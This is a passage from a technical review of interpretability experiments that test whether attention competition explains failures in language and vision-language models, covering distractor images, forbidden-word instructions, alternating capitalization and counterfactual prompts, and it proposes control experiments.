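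The model picked the relevant image in 82 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Naming that image in the prompt also recovered little of the lost performance. On a more lenient measure, which averages over the rotations, the distractors lowered the score by 13.1 points and naming the image recovered 2.3.

Huynh and colleagues argue that distractors interfere through the text tokens, which take in information from the images in the middle layers and pass it on. To test this, they ran four knockouts in layers 9 to 17. For each knockout, they counted how many of the 2,323 answers that the distractors had made wrong became correct again, and how many of the 4,118 answers that had stayed correct despite the distractors became wrong.

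| Attention blocked in layers 9–17 | Spoiled answers restored | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| From all other tokens to the distractors | 56% | 5% |
| From the text after the images to the distractors | 47% | 5% |
| From the final position to the distractors | 3% | 2% |
| From each image to everything before it | 10% | 57% |

The text block restored only 19 percent of spoiled answers when applied in layers 0 to 8 and 7 percent in layers 18 to 27. The effect therefore depends on the middle layers. It must also depend on the question and the other text before the final position, because blocking that position does so little.

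The full block in the first row also restored 92 percent of the answers that the text block restored, so the two blocks mostly repair the same failures. This overlap doesn't show why, because the full block includes every edge in the text block, and so both remove the same content from the text tokens and free the same attention there. The text block restored only about three quarters of the answers that the full block did. The rest may depend on the relevant image attending to distractors that came before it.

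The last row needs more caution. It comes from a mask that other researchers proposed to keep images separate, and Huynh and colleagues take its poor result as evidence that the text route matters more. But the mask also prevents the images from reading the system header, which contains the first token, an attention sink, so the image tokens must put all that attention on their own image instead. Losing the sink could explain much of the damage, because the full block also stops the relevant image from reading distractors but leaves the header readable, and it damages only 5 percent of right answers.

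### Removed content or returned attention

Either removing the distractors' content or freeing the attention they received could have restored the answers. The attention measurements seem at first to support redistribution of attention. Question tokens give about 10 to 15 percent of their attention to images, and this total changes little as distractors are added. The relevant image's share of that total falls from 57–66 percent with one distractor to 23–39 percent with five.

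The renormalization rule suggests, however, that the block restored little of the attention the relevant image had lost to distractors. Suppose a head gives 12.5 percent of its attention to images and the relevant image gets 30 percent of that. The relevant image then holds 3.75 percent of all attention, and the distractors 8.75 percent. Blocking the distractors raises the relevant image's share only to 4.1 percent, because about 96 percent of the freed attention goes to text. With only one distractor, the relevant image would have held around 7.5 percent.

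In a head like this, the removal of content is the more likely explanation. But some heads may attend mostly to images. If a head gave images 90 percent of its attention, divided in the same proportions, the block would raise the relevant image's weight from 0.27 to 0.73. Huynh and colleagues report averages over heads and don't report attention weights after the block, so their results don't show which kind of head restored the answers.

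The averages also can't show whether the relevant image lost attention because its competitors grew stronger or because its own scores fell. When the number of distractors rises from one to five, the relevant image loses about half its weight while the text loses almost nothing. In a single head, that would suggest the image had become a poorer match for the queries. But averages over heads can show the same pattern when only the competitors have changed, so the ratio test has to be run on each head separately.

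Huynh and colleagues also replaced the distractors with black images of the same size, which kept the number and positions of the tokens. Five black images lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 13.1 for five real distractors, so the number of extra tokens explains little of the loss. But a black image has different keys as well as different values and may attract less attention, so this control doesn't separate the effect of the distractors' content from the effect of the attention they draw.

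The black-image run would, however, make a good baseline for pattern patching, since the tokens line up. Huynh and colleagues didn't try this, but an experimenter could give the question tokens their attention patterns from the black-image run while keeping the values from the run with real distractors. They also didn't run a simpler test, which is to zero the text tokens' attention weights on the distractors without renormalizing. If that restored nearly 47 percent of the spoiled answers, removing the distractors' content would be enough to explain the result.

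They did show that training can reduce the problem. A version of the model trained to give the same answers with and without distractors reached 67.0 percent accuracy with five distractors, and its question tokens attended more to the relevant image. But a version trained on the same data without the consistency requirement showed the same kind of shift in attention and reached 64.1 percent. The experiment did not test whether this shift caused the improvement in accuracy.

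### Damage from the block itself

Huynh and colleagues restored 76 percent of the spoiled answers by applying the full block in all 28 layers. No token that feeds the answer could then attend to a distractor, so neither the distractors' content nor the attention they draw can explain the remaining 24 percent. The prompt still differed from the single-image version in its extra image delimiters and in the position gaps that the blocked tokens left.

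Such gaps can matter a great deal in long texts. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) masked all the distracting text between the evidence and the question. Performance still fell by at least 7.9 percent with 30,000 masked tokens, which the paper presents as evidence that length is harmful even without distraction.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes this reading. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, accuracy was 96 to 99 percent when the model could attend to the filler and 48 to 54 percent when a mask blocked it. The paper attributes the loss to long positional gaps that do not occur in training. The attention freed by masking is a poor alternative explanation, because the masked prompt leaves the model the same tokens to attend to as a prompt with no filler and differs from it only in the positional gap.

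This effect varies in size between models and grows with the gap, and the gaps in the image experiment were much shorter. Still, blocking attention to tokens can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to their content or to competition for attention. In a test of suppression, that drop would hide part of the recovery and could make a harmless token look useful.

### Forbidden words

Language models often use a word after being told not to. One explanation is that naming the word draws attention to it and away from the prohibition. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, each with an instruction not to use the expected word. The model's most likely answer used the forbidden word in 624 cases.

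Failures were more common when the model strongly favoured the word to begin with. Rana therefore compared failures and successes among prompts where the word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction. The table shows attention from the position where the answer begins, averaged over heads and layers.

| Attention to | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden word in the instruction | 1.1% | 1.2% |
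| "Do not" | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| The question | 21.1% | 21.3% |

Across all the prompts, Rana found that the forbidden word received more attention than "Do not" in 89.6 percent of failures and 92.6 percent of successes. Because the pattern was also common in successes, its frequency in failures is not strong evidence for the distraction explanation.

The weights are also too small for much redistribution in an average head, since blocking a word that holds 1.2 percent of the attention raises every other weight by a factor of only 1.012. Failures and successes differed more in the last layer's output. Its multilayer perceptron added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while its attention heads subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes.

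Rana's patching results show that attention is still relevant. For 250 of the prompts, Rana replaced the residual stream at the answer position with the one from a run without the instruction, one layer at a time. In successes, patching after layer 27, the last layer, raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. This increase was inevitable, since replacing the final residual stream reproduces the other run's output. Patching after layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24, and patching after earlier layers raised it by at most 0.07.

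After a patch at layer 25, the instruction can affect the answer only through attention in layers 26 and 27, yet most of the suppression remains. Attention in these late layers must therefore carry the instruction's effect when the model follows it, even though the average attention weights look the same when the model doesn't. Replacing the attention output of any single layer changed the probability by no more than 0.10, so more than one layer may be involved.

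These patches replace patterns and values together. To separate their effects, an experimenter could write two instructions that forbid different words with the same number of tokens, then swap only the patterns or only the values in the last two layers. Rana left knockouts and tests of individual heads to later work.

Individual heads may well differ from the average. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-8B with instructions to avoid a concept and instructions to include it. Average attention to the concept's name was slightly lower under the prohibition, but one head in layer 14 gave it 6.8 percentage points more. That was the largest increase among the heads they examined, so it would probably be smaller on new prompts. They also excluded replies that mentioned the forbidden concept, so their comparison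 can't explain failures to obey the prohibition, and they did not intervene on attention.

Researchers have also found that adversarial text can shift a model's attention away from a harmful request, but this finding does not establish whether the shift itself changes the response.

### Unusual capitalization

*Attention is Case-Sensitive* argues that a phrase in alternating capitals can deprive the surrounding text of attention and so lower accuracy. The study changed the letter case of the correct answer in the prompt and measured attention and accuracy, but it did not intervene on attention inside the models.

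| Case of the answer, with the rest in lower case or unchanged | Change in attention to the answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Upper case | About +2 points | Up to 1.85 points higher |
| Alternating case | About +2.8 points | Lower, by up to 2.88 points |

Attention increases by similar amounts, but accuracy moves in opposite directions. For starvation to explain this, less than one extra point of attention would have to turn a gain in accuracy into a loss. In one head of layer 24, attention rose much more under alternating case, by 18.9 points, and the paper cites this head as an example of the surrounding text being starved of attention.

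In most heads, the other words seem to lose little attention. On one benchmark, alternating case raised the answer's share of attention from 6.1 to 10.4 percent, so the other words kept about 95 percent of their original attention. This probably overstates the loss, because the researchers excluded special tokens and the system prompt, then rescaled the remaining attention to sum to one. If the excluded tokens had held 80 percent of the attention, and only the answer's score had changed, the other words would have lost about 1 percent of theirs.

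The measure also sums attention over all the tokens in the answer. Alternating case can split a word into more tokens, and that alone may raise the sum.

Disrupted meaning is a strong rival explanation. In layer 24, the hidden states had an average cosine similarity to those of the normally written version of 0.341 under alternating case and 0.496 under upper case. The paper attributes this drift to the shift in attention, but breaking a word into unfamiliar pieces could also produce it. The competitor is also the correct answer, so extra attention to it would be an odd cause of errors if its content were intact. Upper case may improve results simply because the capitals mark the correct option.

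Two edits would test starvation without requiring the tokens to line up. The first keeps the alternating capitals but lowers the total attention the phrase receives to its level under normal spelling. If accuracy recovers, the extra attention was causing the errors. The second keeps normal spelling but raises the phrase's attention scores until it receives as much attention as the alternating version did. If accuracy doesn't fall, the extra attention alone is not enough to cause the errors.

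### A false statement against a known fact

Given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a model can repeat "Google" or recall "Apple". Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied 10,000 such prompts in *Competition of Mechanisms*. GPT-2 Small favoured the false answer over the true one in 96 percent of them.

Ortu and colleagues found that two of the heads that most favoured the true answer, L10H7 and L11H10, attend mainly to the false answer and lower its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average. Together they supply about 70 percent of the attention heads' total opposition to the false answer. L10H7 is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues had described. Lowering the logit directly differs from redistribution, in which the false answer, "Google", would draw attention away from the words that evoke the true answer, "Apple".

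To test the heads' influence, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by five. The true answer then ranked above the false one in 50 percent of prompts, up from 4 percent. In Pythia-6.9B, the same edit to three heads raised the rate from 30 to 50 percent.

The edit came after the softmax and left the other weights unchanged, so redistribution in the edited heads can't explain the result. The direction of the effect also fits negative output, since more attention to the competitor helped the target. But the edit turns a weight of 0.5 into 2.5, which no softmax could produce, so the experiment doesn't show how large an effect these heads could have within their normal range.

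Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work and found that GPT-2 Small could recall the fact for only 5,179 of the original 10,000 prompts, although the dataset was supposed to contain only facts it could recall. After correcting this, they still confirmed the main results in both models.

The heads' effect is clearest in a variant that ended with a question. Before the edit, GPT-2 Small gave 2,158 true answers and 2,171 false ones. Afterwards it gave 2,751 true answers, 175 false ones, and neither in about 1,400 cases, so most of the lost false answers did not become true ones. The heads remove support for the false answer, and the model gives the true answer only when that answer ranks next.

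The result is less general than it first appeared. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found no comparable small group of heads, and their edits raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent. After the edit, GPT-2 Small gave the true answer mainly in categories such as cars and electronics, where the product's name often contains the company's. In most other categories it still gave the false answer.

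Redistribution could still occur in the heads that copy the false answer. If those heads would otherwise attend to the subject, "iPhone", the false answer may be drawing away attention that would help the model recall the fact. One could test this by blocking attention to the false answer in those heads and comparing the effect with that of zeroing its value vector there.

### Reading the results together

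In the table below, the target T favours the right answer and C is the suspected competitor. Each cell gives the change in the logit difference favouring that answer, assuming control edits have no similar effect. For pattern patching, the experimenter zeroes C's value in both runs, so that moving attention off C doesn't also remove its content. The recomputation column covers an edit to an earlier component that strengthens C's key or supplies its content.

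A knockout that restores the answer fits any of the first four rows, which is how far the evidence on irrelevant images goes.

| Knockout of C | Zeroing C's value | Restoring the baseline pattern | Editing what feeds C, with later patterns frozen or recomputed | Reading supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | No change | Rises | Rises only if patterns recompute | C suppresses T by redistribution, provided that T gains the attention and its ratio to other tokens is the same in both prompts |
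| Rises | Rises about as much | Little change | Rises about as much with patterns frozen | C's content works against the answer |
| Rises | Rises, but less | Rises | Rises with patterns frozen, and more if they recompute | C suppresses the answer in both ways |
| Rises | No change | No change | Rises only if patterns recompute | C holds as much attention in the baseline prompt, as a sink would, so it doesn't explain the difference between the prompts |
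| Little change | No change | Rises | Little change either way | T's own score fell, if its ratio to other tokens is also lower than in the baseline |
| Little change | Falls | Rises | Falls with patterns frozen, but changes little if they recompute | C takes attention from T but supplies useful content, and the two effects cancel |
| No change at the answer position | No change there | No change there | Rises only if patterns at earlier positions recompute | The competition happens earlier, at a token that relays T's content |
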